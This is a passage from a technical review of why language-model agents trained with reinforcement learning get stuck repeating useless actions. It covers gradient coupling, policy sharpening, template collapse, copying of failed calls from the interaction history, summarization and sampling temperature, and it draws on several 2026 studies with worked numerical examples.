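If the good action starts at 0.5, the flawed action begins to fall only once the good action has reached 0.8. Until then, the agent learns both. If the flawed action has meanwhile risen to 0.8, its correction is down to 0.016, and the good action has to reach 0.88 before the flawed action begins to fall. In the first row, the agent hardly ever takes the good action and so gets little reinforcement for it. The flawed action therefore falls at first, then starts to rise when the good action passes 0.2.

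With stronger coupling, the good action has to reach a higher value before the flawed one falls. When $\delta$ is 0.9, it has to reach 0.90 before a flawed action at 0.6 falls. Several good samples can also strengthen the same flawed action. For example, first openings of drawers 1, 2 and 3 might all strengthen a repeat at drawer 1. If each does so as strongly as the good action in the table, each has to reach 0.94 before the repeat falls. With ten such samples, each has to reach 0.98.

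In an appendix, Liu and colleagues make the same point for several good samples, and Theorem A.1 is meant to make it precise. But the theorem omits a logarithm that appears in its own derivation, and the derivation gives only a necessary condition, so it doesn't show exactly when a flawed action's probability starts to fall. The qualitative point doesn't depend on the theorem, since it also follows from the simpler calculation above.

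The paper also claims that the gap between the two probabilities will widen, because $A_1+\delta A_2$ is at least as large as $A_2+\delta A_1$. That inequality holds whenever the coupling is at most 1, but it compares advantages, and an update of the same size changes a probability less when that probability is near 0 or 1. Suppose the good action has probability 0.9, the flawed action has probability 0.5, the coupling is 0.9, and the good action's benefit is ten times the flaw's risk. If the effective advantages act on log-odds, the flawed action gains about 2.3 times as much probability as the good one, so the gap narrows for a while.

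### What a cold start changes

In this model, a cold start can help by lowering the flawed action's initial probability and by raising the good action's, which leaves GRPO less to reinforce. With the numbers from the table, a good action at 0.5 and a flawed one at 0.6 both become more likely. If a cold start brings the good action to 0.9 and the flawed one to 0.2, the correction to the flawed action (0.016) exceeds the push on it (0.0135), so its probability falls from the beginning.

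Liu and colleagues emphasise the first route, arguing that a cold start should place flawed actions well below 0.5 and that reinforcement learning can otherwise be counterproductive. Their results show a large benefit from a cold start, at least in task success. On new types of ScienceWorld task, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO reached 26.6% without a cold start and 41.4% with one. The gap was even wider on new types of ALFWorld task.

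The table gives the revised paper's success rates for Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, after GRPO, first without a cold start and then with one.

| Test tasks | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks used in reinforcement learning | 82.7% → 88.3% | 33.2% → 53.1% |
| New tasks of familiar types | 69.4% → 87.2% | 30.5% → 51.3% |
| New types of task | 39.7% → 50.4% | 14.2% → 28.4% |

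A cold start would improve these results even if there were no coupling. Before training, this model solved only 0.4% of the ScienceWorld tasks that Liu and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, so almost all of its first groups would have given GRPO no signal. The example trajectories also came from the much larger DeepSeek-V3, so the agent learned both how to do the tasks and which mistakes to avoid. None of the figures show how likely repeated actions were before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether the cold start moved their probability out of the dangerous range.

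Imitation doesn't always lower that probability either. Qiao and colleagues' smaller ALFWorld agent was still highly repetitive after imitating a teacher. Its share of repeats then more than halved under GRPO, although the danger zone argument would lead us to expect GRPO to struggle with such an agent. This is evidence against runaway growth in general, but it doesn't rule it out in particular situations, because a high share of repeats across whole runs can come from either many moderate probabilities or a few very high ones.

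### Whether coupling causes the repeats

The account better explains why flaws might become more common early in training than why they would keep increasing. A flawed action should gain probability while the agent is still learning similar good actions, then lose it. Liu and colleagues' curves for individual bad actions partly fit this pattern. Bad actions began to grow less consistent once good actions were relatively consistent, though some bad actions remained highly consistent.

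Their repetition curve is harder to explain this way, because the share of high-consistency repeats kept growing. An agent that has succeeded in ALFWorld for many updates presumably already opens a closed drawer almost every time it needs to. Reinforcement of that action should be weak by then, so it should do little to strengthen reopening the drawer. The growth could continue if the agent did not yet take other good actions consistently, or if the repeats were so harmless that even slight strengthening was enough to make them more consistent. But chance drift or a change in the situations tested could also make some harmless repeats more consistent.

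If coupling is responsible, the repeats that become more consistent should mostly share their wording with actions that GRPO is reinforcing elsewhere at the time. For example, reopening a drawer would become more consistent while the agent was learning to open drawers, and this increase would slow once it had learned. Under drift, the increase wouldn't depend on shared wording. Liu and colleagues report only the overall share of high-consistency repeats, so their results can't distinguish coupling from drift.

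A more decisive test would track a fixed set of situations in which the agent repeats itself. At each update, one could split the gradient into the part from attempts at those situations and the part from everything else, then calculate how much each changes the probability of the repeat. If coupling is the cause, the part from everything else should account for the rise in that probability, and the part from those situations should oppose it. One could then train a second agent without the updates on first openings and see whether reopening still becomes more consistent, although that agent might also search less well.

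Liu and colleagues' own remedy trains the agent to classify actions as good or bad. This is a less direct test because it can also teach the agent to recognise mistakes. A much larger model than theirs may represent a closed drawer and an empty one more distinctly, and an update for one would then affect the other less, but their experiments do not show how coupling changes with model size.

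## How training narrows an agent's behaviour

Repeats could also become more consistent because training makes the agent more decisive about everything. On this explanation, the agent already leaned towards trying drawer 1 a second time, and reinforcement learning strengthened that leaning along with all its others.

### Entropy and sharpening

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For actions with probabilities $p_i$, it is

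$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

An agent that chooses evenly among four drawers has an entropy of 2 bits, and one that always opens drawer 1 has an entropy of zero. If the agent can only reopen drawer 1 or leave it, its entropy falls from 0.97 bits to 0.29 bits as the probability of reopening it rises from 0.6 to 0.95.

A policy sharpens when probability moves towards the choices it already favours. A simple model of this doubles the log-odds of every choice. With two actions, that turns a probability $p$ into

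$$p' = \frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

which has the same effect as halving the temperature. The table shows what happens to repeats with different starting probabilities, and how often each would recur in at least 5 of 10 samples.

| Repeat probability before | After | At least 5 in 10, before | At least 5 in 10, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 15% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 62% | 62% |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 83% | 95% |
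| 0.9 | 0.99 | over 99% | over 99% |

During training, some repeated actions become more likely and others less likely, a pattern that Liu and colleagues attribute to gradient coupling. Even a repeat with a probability below 0.5 can become more likely if it is the agent's most likely choice. For example, if the repeat has a probability of 0.4 and three alternatives have 0.2 each, halving the temperature raises the repeat's probability to 0.57.

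Sharpening could also explain how consistency rises while repetition falls. Suppose an agent repeats an action with probability 0.6 in ten situations and 0.3 in ten others. If sharpening doubles the log-odds of repeating, the expected number of repeats falls from 9 to about 8.5. If a researcher resampled all 20 situations before and after sharpening, the share classed as highly consistent would barely change (from 49% to 48%). But Liu and colleagues test only repeats that have occurred, and among those the share would rise from 61% to 78%.

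Outcome reward can favour sharpening even when sharpening makes some mistakes more likely. Suppose an agent faces ten choices between two actions. In eight of them it picks the right action with probability 0.7, and in the other two it uselessly repeats an earlier action with probability 0.6. Sharpening that doubles the log-odds of every choice raises the average share of right choices from 64% to 74%, although the two repeats become more likely. Correcting those two choices separately would be better still, but a change that affects all ten at once may be easier to learn.

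General sharpening also spreads from one situation to others, so this explanation overlaps with gradient coupling. But coupling should mainly strengthen repeated actions that resemble those GRPO is reinforcing at the time, while general sharpening should strengthen whatever actions the agent already prefers.

Distinguishing general sharpening from an effect specific to repeats would require tracking comparable actions that are not repeats. For example, an agent with two unopened cabinets might choose cabinet 2 with probability 0.6, although neither is more promising. A researcher could pair this choice with a harmless repeat that also starts at 0.6 and resample both as training continues. If both preferences strengthen equally, general sharpening is enough to explain the change. If the preference for the repeat strengthens more, something else must be contributing.

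An action that recurs in many of ten samples may do so partly by luck, so the researcher should select actions with one set of samples and measure their starting consistency with another. Liu and colleagues tracked both good and bad actions, but the good ones cannot serve as a control for this luck because reward reinforces them.

Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, found a similar split in whether agents solve whole tasks. They compared models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant or agent, and gave each model 128 attempts per task. These are the results for the open model Gemma-4-31B in the simulated shop WebShop.

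| Outcome over 128 attempts | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0% of tasks | 26.0% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The trained model was more reliable on a single attempt, but there were more tasks that it never solved. Gemma-4 showed the steepest change of the four model families in the study. The models' developers have not fully disclosed their training recipes, which may include imitation as well as reinforcement learning. Oh and colleagues also gave the untrained models a helpful prompt and a more lenient way of issuing commands, so training was not the only difference. They measured task success and did not count repeated actions.

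### Collapse into stock phrases

In some training runs, an agent's behaviour narrows and its performance then collapses. In the *RAGEN* experiments, Wang and colleagues trained 0.5-billion-parameter models on a bandit game, Sokoban and Frozen Lake, and a 3-billion-parameter model on WebShop. Performance in the bandit game and Sokoban improved at first and later collapsed. Training on WebShop stayed stable, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the model's better starting performance there.

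The "Echo Trap" is easy to see in the bandit game, where the agent chooses between two options called Dragon and Phoenix. Phoenix always gives a reward of 0.15, while Dragon gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing, so Dragon is better on average. Before training, the agent offered various ideas about what the names might imply. By step 150, its sample replies contained little more than a statement that it would pick Dragon, which was the right choice but no longer came with a justification.

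Wang and colleagues looked for early signs of collapse, including the standard deviation of rewards among attempts at the same task and the gradient norm. The gradient norm measures the size of the change to the model that a batch of training data implies. The table gives approximate training steps, and the reward figures come from runs that used PPO.

| Environment | Reward spread falls or reaches its low | Average reward peaks or collapses | Gradient spikes |
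|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 70 | Peaks at 120 | 170 |
| Frozen Lake | 40 | Collapses at 90 | 90 |
| Sokoban | 10 | Collapses at 10 | 110 |

The reward spread usually moved first, and the runs rarely recovered once the gradients spiked. But a narrow spread does not always mean that behaviour has narrowed. In Frozen Lake, the spread fell while performance was close to its best, and a group in which every attempt succeeds has no spread. In the bandit game, an agent that always picks Phoenix and one that always picks Dragon are both completely predictable, but their spreads are 0 and 0.43. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent first learns to choose the safe option and later the risky one, which could explain the low in the spread at step 70.

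Under GRPO, sudden rises or erratic changes in entropy often accompanied collapse in the bandit game and Sokoban, whereas entropy declined steadily in a healthy run on Frozen Lake. General sharpening would only lower entropy, so it can't fully explain these failures.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues ranked tasks by their reward spread and trained only on trajectories from the tasks with the widest spread. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of the data extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse. GRPO benefited less, which makes sense because a group with identical rewards already has an advantage of zero. PPO instead compares rewards with a second model's estimates, so errors in those estimates can still produce updates when every attempt has the same outcome.

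These results concern repeated reasoning more than repeated actions. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often an agent repeated an action that had gained it nothing. They only give examples, such as a small Frozen Lake agent that kept to one plan whatever happened and a small WebShop agent that kept selecting irrelevant options. Their data do not show whether such loops became more common or more consistent during training.

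### Varied reasoning that ignores the situation

An agent can word its reasoning in many ways and still pay no attention to the drawer. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. They divide the variety in an agent's reasoning $Z$ into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is everything in the prompt and $Z$ is the agent's reasoning. The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning varies when the agent sees the same prompt many times. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the prompt.

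Suppose the agent is equally likely to face a closed drawer or an empty one, and it has four stock sentences. If it uses two of them only for closed drawers and the other two only for empty ones, the conditional entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is 1 bit. If it picks among all four at random whichever drawer it faces, the conditional entropy rises to 2 bits and the mutual information falls to zero. The agent's reasoning no longer distinguishes the two drawers, but someone tracking only conditional entropy would think it had become richer.

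Mutual information is hard to calculate for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it with a matching test. For each piece of reasoning, they find the prompt in the batch under which the model would most probably have written it. If reasoning depends on the situation, this should usually be the true prompt. With 64 prompts, reasoning that did not depend on the prompt would be matched correctly only 1.56% of the time.

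During training without filtering, the matching score fell before task success did, while conditional entropy stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, one version of the mutual information score had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. Mutual information was therefore the better indicator of task success, though not a very precise one.

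Wang and colleagues argue that an agent's responses to different situations become more alike when every attempt in a group earns about the same reward. They attribute this to the other two terms in the training objective, a penalty for moving away from the original model and a bonus for varied output, which dominate the update when rewards are similar. The bonus could plausibly make responses to different situations more alike. It is less clear why the penalty would, since it pulls the agent towards a model whose reasoning may have depended more on the prompt.

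To test the explanation, they trained four Sokoban agents, each on a quarter of the tasks ranked by reward spread.

| Tasks used for training | Success rate | Mutual information score |
|---|---|---|
| Widest reward spread | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second widest | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Second narrowest | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Narrowest | 11.0% | 0.73 |

Wider reward spread was associated with better results and with reasoning that depended more on the prompt. However, another experiment suggests that an agent can improve while its reasoning becomes more generic. When Wang and colleagues kept all tasks but trained only on the best and worst attempts at each, success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the mutual information score, which measures how much the reasoning depends on the prompt, fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

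An agent that writes the same kind of reasoning about a closed drawer and an empty one seems likely to reopen the empty one. This is an inference, because *RAGEN-2* measured reasoning text, not repeated actions. One could apply the same analysis to actions by measuring how much an agent's next action depends on whether it has already tried that action.

### Reasoning before acting

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, measured the variety of actions more directly by calculating entropy over only the tokens that name the action. During training in ALFWorld, this entropy was generally lower for agents that reasoned before acting than for agents that acted without reasoning. Zhang and Zhang call this effect "exploration contraction" and argue that it makes the agent settle on a policy too early.

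Agents trained with GRPO often did better without the reasoning. On ALFWorld, a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded 83.6% of the time without it and 72.8% with it, while a model with 7 billion succeeded 86.8% of the time without it and 77.6% with it. But the smaller model did slightly worse without reasoning when trained with PPO, and when trained by imitation alone, its success rate fell from 39.7% with reasoning to 19.9% without.

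An agent's action entropy can be lower after reasoning even if its actions still vary between samples. Suppose the agent's reasoning leads it to choose drawer 2 in half of the samples and drawer 3 in the other half. The entropy of the action is zero once the reasoning is fixed, but 1 bit across samples. Zhang and Zhang argue that varied reasoning often ends in the same action, but the average entropy of action tokens can't confirm this. Liu and colleagues sample the next action many times, which is a better test if each sample includes new reasoning.

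Zhang and Zhang then trained agents to name an action before explaining it, and later switched them back to the usual order. This raised the smaller model's ALFWorld success to 83%, compared with 73% for ordinary GRPO. Two simpler ways of adding variety helped less. A higher sampling temperature gave 75%, and an entropy bonus gave 78%. Early variety therefore seems useful, but Zhang and Zhang did not measure repeated actions, so it is unknown whether these agents succeeded more often because they got stuck less.

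Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found, by contrast, that reasoning increased exploration. They gave Gemma2 models a bandit game with 10 or 20 buttons and 50 turns, and measured the share of buttons that an agent pressed at least once. With 10 buttons, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65% when they reasoned first, but without reasoning, all models tried only about 25%. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%.

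Schmied and colleagues report that the agents tended to settle on the best button among the few they had tried, and stopped trying new ones after about 10 turns. Even when the largest model reasoned correctly about how to play, it chose the greedy action, the button that had worked best so far, 64% of the time. The smallest model tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in its prompt.

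These measurements were taken before reinforcement learning, so it can't have caused the greediness. When Schmied and colleagues trained the models, exploration increased but was still not optimal. Their agents received a reward after each button press, which makes the benefit of trying something new much easier to detect than a single reward at the end would. Still, the result suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow behaviour.

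Coverage is also a poor measure of useless repetition, because it shows how many actions were repeats but not which ones were wasted. An agent that tries all 10 buttons in 50 turns must repeat a button on 40 of them, and one that tries 6.5 buttons on average repeats on 43.5. Most of these repeats can be sensible, because the payoffs are random and pressing a button again gives new information about it.

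### Questions that bring no new information

Training can improve an agent's results without making it better at finding things out. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which the agent has to ask for the information it needs. In one of them, MediQ, the agent questions a simulated patient and then answers a multiple-choice medical question. They scored each question the agent asked by how many new clinical facts it brought out.

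Training with outcome rewards improved the agent's final results, but the information it gained per question stayed flat or fell. To see how much the agent relied on the patient, Zou and colleagues replaced every patient reply with "Unknown". This lowered the untrained agent's score by 10.75 points, from 41.25 to 30.50, but the trained agent's score by only 5.5 points, from 61.00 to 55.50. A measure of how far the agent kept to its first judgment rose from 78.7 to 92.8 with training.

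They attribute this to two weaknesses that sustain each other. If the agent makes poor use of the replies, a good question hardly improves its final answer, so outcome reward does little to reinforce asking good questions. If it asks poor questions, the replies contain little for it to learn from. Suppose a good question would raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points if the agent always used the reply. If it uses only one reply in ten, the gain is 2 points, and it takes roughly a hundred times as many training attempts to distinguish that gain from chance.

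Zou and colleagues tested the first part of this account by keeping the agent's questions fixed and changing what processed the replies. When fixed rules or a stronger model processed them, informative questions were much more closely related to reward. The agent had therefore been asking some useful questions without benefiting from them.

The same problem could affect the agent at drawer 1. Opening the drawer is useful only if the agent then treats it as empty, and an agent that ignores what it has just read has no reason to look elsewhere. The MediQ score does not isolate repetition, because neither a repeated question nor a new one that the patient can't answer brings out new facts. The stronger attachment to a first judgment is a measure of belief rather than repeated action.

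In one of the study's experiments, on a customer-service benchmark called τ²-bench, Zou and colleagues gave a negative signal to individual steps with repeated actions, badly formed tool calls or calls that failed to run. Tool errors fell sharply and rewards rose, but the team did not report a separate rate for repeated actions.

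## How the interaction history prompts repetition

An agent can get stuck repeating a failed action before it has had any reinforcement learning. When it tries to open a drawer and fails, its software adds the action "open drawer 1" and the reply "Nothing happens" to the next prompt. Developers include this record so that the agent can avoid making the same mistake, but language models also tend to copy text already in the prompt, so the record can make the agent more likely to repeat the action. The relative strength of these two effects helps determine how likely the agent is to repeat an action when training starts.

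### Copying a failed call

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether a record of a failed call makes a model less likely to write that call again. The six models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and their developers had trained them to follow instructions. In the main environment, a simulated office with 12 tools, typical tasks were to look up a contact or schedule a meeting. Gumaan took correct calls and introduced one mistake into each, such as a missing argument or a misspelled tool name. The test compared the probability of the faulty call given two prompts, one that stopped before the call and one that also contained the call and its error message:

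$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt before the attempt, $a$ is the faulty call and $o$ is the error message. $G$ is positive if the record discourages the call. $G$ was negative for all six models, averaging −17.4, or −1.03 per token of the call, which means the record made each token about 2.8 times as likely on average.

The test also compared the faulty call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. The table shows the faulty call's share of the four calls' combined probability, before and after the record, and how often the model repeated the faulty call word for word at temperature zero.

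| Model | Share before | Share after | Exact repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 14.2% | 87.5% | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 11.7% | 75.3% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3% | 60.2% | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6% | 29.6% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.9% | 24.6% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5.0% | 47.6% | 27% |

The share rose in every model, but nearly all the exact repeats came from the SmolLM2 family. The correct call also became more likely in most models, because most of its words also appear in the faulty one, but its likelihood rose much less.

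To separate copying from the effect of the error message, Gumaan replaced the message with a neutral acknowledgement, "Call recorded." The faulty call's log-probability still rose by 14.5, or 83% of the full effect. The error message accounted for the remaining 2.8, so it made the mistake slightly more likely instead of less, possibly because an error message often has to name the tool and the argument again.

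A second environment used programming problems and real Python error messages. There, the error messages made the models slightly less likely to repeat a faulty program, but the tendency to copy it was many times stronger than this effect.

Making the error message shorter or more detailed had no clear effect in the two models Gumaan used for these comparisons. Quoting the failed call in the error message, as Python often does, made a repeat more likely in SmolLM2-135M but had no clear effect in Qwen2.5-0.5B. A second identical failure raised the log-probability of the call by a further 3.3, and a third brought the increase to 4.0. A loop may therefore become harder to leave as it goes on, with most of the change coming from the second failure.

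The main limitation of this test is that the mistakes were artificial. At temperature zero, none of the models would have made any of them without the record, so the record had a lot of room to raise their probability. By contrast, an agent that gets stuck has usually failed with an action it already favoured.

### Instructions, descriptions and deletion

Gumaan also tested one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on errors it made itself. The model attempted 24 office tasks at temperature zero, with up to six steps each. The table compares ways of handling a failed call. A run counted as ending in a loop if it reached the step limit and contained a repeated action.

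| Handling of a failed call | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure | Runs ending in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error message | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Keep both and add an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replace both with a short description of the error | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Delete both | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Keep both but block exact repeats | 8% | 12% | 42% |

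The written instruction may not have reduced repetition. On matched tasks, the 95% interval for its effect ran from a fall of 44 percentage points to a rise of 12. In the earlier probability test, the same instruction raised the log-probability of the failed call, though by only 0.07. The agent did solve more tasks with the instruction, but the experiment does not show why. An instruction leaves the failed call in the prompt, where the model can still copy it.

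Deleting the failed call removes the text the agent could copy, but it also restores the prompt that led to the mistake, and at temperature zero the same prompt produces the same call. If an agent makes one successful call and then fails five times in the same way, four of its five failures are repeats, which gives the 80% in the table.

A short description of the failure avoids both problems, because it changes the prompt without including the failed call. For example, it might say "attempt 1 failed" and that an argument had the wrong format. This roughly halved the share of repeats, although with 24 tasks the difference could be chance. In one run, the agent still wrote the same faulty call five times in a row, even though the call never appeared in its prompt. It must have arrived at the call again each time from the task and the list of tools.

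Blocking exact repeats had the clearest effect on repetition but did not help the agent solve more tasks. In the same example, the blocked agent kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. The 8% figure does not include these near-repeats.

### Copying the most frequent action

Models can also copy an action that has not failed. Schmied and colleagues tested this in their 10-button game by filling the prompt with a history of random button presses and varying how many times the last button appeared, from 0 to 100. The model had not chosen this button and had no particular reason to prefer it.

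Gemma2 with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent button 96% of the time. It became more certain as the button appeared more often, with a correlation of −0.67 between repetitions and the entropy of its choice. The 27-billion-parameter version chose the most frequent button only 14% of the time and mostly made the greedy choice instead. Its entropy rose with repetition (a correlation of +0.61).

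For the small model, a history full of one action makes that action more likely, even when its reward is low. If the same happens at drawer 1, each repeat makes the next one more likely. Reinforcement fine-tuning led these agents to explore more. It may have weakened the frequency bias, but it may only have reduced their preference for the best button they had found.

Factors other than model size also affect repetition. LLaDA, the diffusion model that favoured failed actions in Qiu and colleagues' ALFWorld test, has 8 billion parameters. The ordinary Qwen model they used for comparison did not favour failed actions. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to the order in which a diffusion model fills in its reply. It fills in the words it is most confident about first and leaves harder choices until later. When it comes to choose an action, the failed one is already in the prompt and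 is an easy way to complete the sentence.

### Observations that do not change

A failed action often leaves the environment unchanged, so the agent sees nearly the same prompt again. Zenkri and Brock suggest this helps sustain loops, because nothing in the new observation points towards a different action.

An experiment with a real robot arm led Zenkri and Brock to wonder whether a model's mistakes about the results of its moves could be helping it. OpenAI's o1 model chose which joint of the lockbox the robot should move, based on either camera images or an exact description of every joint. It solved 8 of 10 trials in both cases, but it needed up to 11 steps with images and up to 15 with the description. It misjudged the result of its last move about 22% of the time with images and 5% with the description.

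This led to their simulated experiment with GPT-4o. The model's success rate rose from 23.3% to about 66% when 40% of the reports about its last move were false. About 80% of trials contained a loop when the reports were accurate, and the loop rate was roughly 26% lower at the 40% error rate. Error rates above 40% led to more loops and fewer successes.

The gain in success is too large to be chance. If half of all moves succeed, an accurate report gives the agent 1 bit of information about its last move, while a report that is wrong 40% of the time gives it only about 0.03 bits. The agent therefore did best when the reports gave it almost no information, which suggests that accurate feedback was keeping it repeating the same actions.

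This does not show that the unchanged observation caused the repetition, because a false report that a joint has moved changes the text of the prompt and also gives the agent a reason to go on to another joint. A better test would vary details irrelevant to the task and keep every report true. If loops then became less common, the change in the text would be enough to explain it. ALFWorld agents already get a little of this variation when their prompt includes a step count, and they still get stuck.

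### Missing records

Agents can copy an earlier action only if it is in the prompt, but they also repeat actions whose records have been removed. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, once the history exceeded about 4,096 tokens, the software kept the instructions, the task and the six most recent messages, and replaced everything in between with a summary written by the agent's own model. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of CodeGym runs with its full history and in 57.3% with summaries. The rate was 51.0% when summarization began at 8,192 tokens and 64.7% when it began at 2,048.

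The effect can also occur in larger models. On the tasks long enough to trigger summarization, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 33.1% of runs with its full history and 61.9% with summaries. But Llama-3.1-8B looped in about 44% of runs either way.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of a missing record directly. At the 300 points where Qwen3-8B had repeated its latest call in 3.3% of samples, they removed that call and its result from the prompt, and the repetition rate rose to 48.8%. This is strong evidence that the record prevents repetition, because the rest of the prompt was the same.

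Even with full history, the loop rate was 29.0%, partly because small risks add up over a run. If an agent has a 3.3% chance of repeating itself at each of 12 steps, about a third of its runs will contain at least one repeat. The extra loops with summaries came mainly from missing records, since 25.2% of runs repeated a call that was still in the prompt word for word, while another 32.1% repeated only calls that the software had summarized.

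Loop rates were still 52.0% to 62.7% when summaries listed the agent's past actions. The wording of the record does not seem to explain these rates. At points where Qwen3-8B had looped, it repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record, 16.5% when the summary stated the call and its result in one line, and 43.3% with no record.

### When a record helps

These results seem to contradict the copying experiment. Adding a record made the same call more likely in Gumaan's probability test, but much less likely in the results from Chen and colleagues. The difference comes partly from how likely the call was to begin with.

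Suppose that, once the record is in the prompt, the agent copies the earlier call with probability $k$. Otherwise it takes the result into account and chooses the same call with probability $r$. The total probability of a repeat is then

$$p_{\text{after}} = k + (1-k)\,r$$

If $k$ is 0.1 and $r$ is 0.05, this comes to about 15%. The same mixture of copying and learning from the result can therefore raise the probability of an artificial mistake that the agent would have made 0.1% of the time and lower the probability of a call that it would have made 74% of the time.

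The starting points in the two studies differed by about this much. The models would rarely have made the faulty calls in Gumaan's study. Chen and colleagues resampled Qwen3-8B from the point just before it first made a call that it later repeated, and it chose that call in 73.7% of samples. The two studies also agree when the agent makes its own mistakes, since deleting failed calls in Gumaan's full runs raised the share of repeats from 31% to 80%.

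Copying may also be weaker in Qwen3-8B than in the smaller models. Chen and colleagues tested several versions of the prompt at 150 looping points and at 80 points where an earlier retry had produced a new result. The table gives the share of samples in which the agent chose the call.

| Content of the prompt | Repeating was useless | Retrying was reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| History before the first attempt | 73.7% | 68.4% |
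| The same, with a note that the agent had proposed the call but not run it | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| The same, with a note that also gave the call's result | 29.0% | 20.6% |
| History up to just after the first attempt | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Full history | 16.5% | 51.7% |
| Full history without the record of the earlier attempt | 53.3% | 64.8% |

Mentioning the call had almost no effect on whether the agent chose it, so there is no sign here of the strong copying that Gumaan found. Adding the result had a large effect.

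Weaker copying in a larger model would fit the trend within the SmolLM2 family, where the contribution of copying fell from 21.7 at 135 million parameters to 11.7 at 1.7 billion, while that of the error message hardly changed. Extending the trend across all six models would bring the total effect to zero at about 38 billion parameters, but Gumaan warns against relying on this figure. Leaving out a single model moves it to between 20 and 79 billion, depending on the model.

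Whether the call failed probably matters too. If the agent opens drawer 1 and finds it empty, the call has provided the information it needed, and the agent can move on. If it tries to send a message but gets the address format wrong, it still has to send the message, and the correct next call will look much like the failed one. Copying is riskier after the failed call because most of that call is correct.

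### Sampling temperature

Temperature determines how a preference for an action turns into repetition. If the agent can only reopen drawer 1 or leave it, and reopens it with probability $p$ at a temperature of 1, then at temperature $T$ the odds of reopening it are

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}$$

These odds are also the average number of times the agent reopens the drawer before leaving, assuming that the probability stays the same.

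| Repeat probability at temperature 1 | Repeats at 0 | Repeats at 0.7 | Repeats at 1 | Repeats at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | No exit | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.95 | No exit | 67 | 19 | 7 |

A higher temperature shortens loops that the agent strongly favours, but it adds occasional repeats that would never happen at temperature zero. This may be why a temperature of 0.7 did not lower Qwen3-8B's loop rate, since that rate does not measure how long loops last. Runs at 0.7 were also about two steps longer on average, which gave the agent more chances to repeat itself.

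Chen and colleagues also tried a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. This should make copying harder, but the loop rate was 65.7% with the penalty and 57.3% without it. The penalty also affects words the agent needs for a correct call, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of copying. It does show that penalizing repeated tokens is a poor way to prevent action loops.

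Sampling only partly solves the problem of deleted records. Gumaan points out that an agent with some randomness could choose a different call after a deletion. But at a temperature of 0.7, Qwen3-8B still repeated the call in 53.3% of samples when the record of that call was missing (last row of the table of prompt versions).

### Comparing checkpoints fairly

Summarization alone nearly doubled Qwen3-8B's loop rate, so a study that compares checkpoints has to use the same prompt format, history length and temperature for each. Otherwise, a change in the prompt could look like an effect of training.

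Training can change an agent's history even when the software stays the same. If the agent starts to write longer reasoning, it may reach a token limit and lose older records sooner. If it writes its own summaries, training can change what they leave out. An agent that repeats itself more also fills its prompts with more copies of the same action, which can make the next repeat more likely. Liu and colleagues had each checkpoint generate its own trajectories, so their later checkpoints may have differed in their histories as well as their policies.

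A researcher could separate these effects by saving the prompts from an early and a late checkpoint, then testing both checkpoints on both sets of prompts. The repeat rates in the table are invented.

| Model | Prompts from early runs | Prompts from late runs |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 30% | 45% |
| Late checkpoint | 32% | 47% |

If each model were tested only on its own prompts, repetition would appear to rise from 30% to 47% during training. On identical prompts, the model from late in training repeats itself only 2 percentage points more often, so nearly all of the rise comes from the interaction histories. Running Gumaan's test with a neutral acknowledgement on the same prompts would also show whether training had made the model more likely to copy.

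## Training methods that reduce repetition and what they reveal about its cause

Researchers can also test an explanation by removing the supposed cause and checking whether repetition falls. This works only if the remedy changes nothing else, and many remedies would reduce repetition whatever its cause.

Suppose developers subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward when the agent reopens the empty drawer. The reasoning behind Lemma 3.1 then gives the repeat an expected advantage of

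$$-(r+\lambda)\,q(1-q)$$

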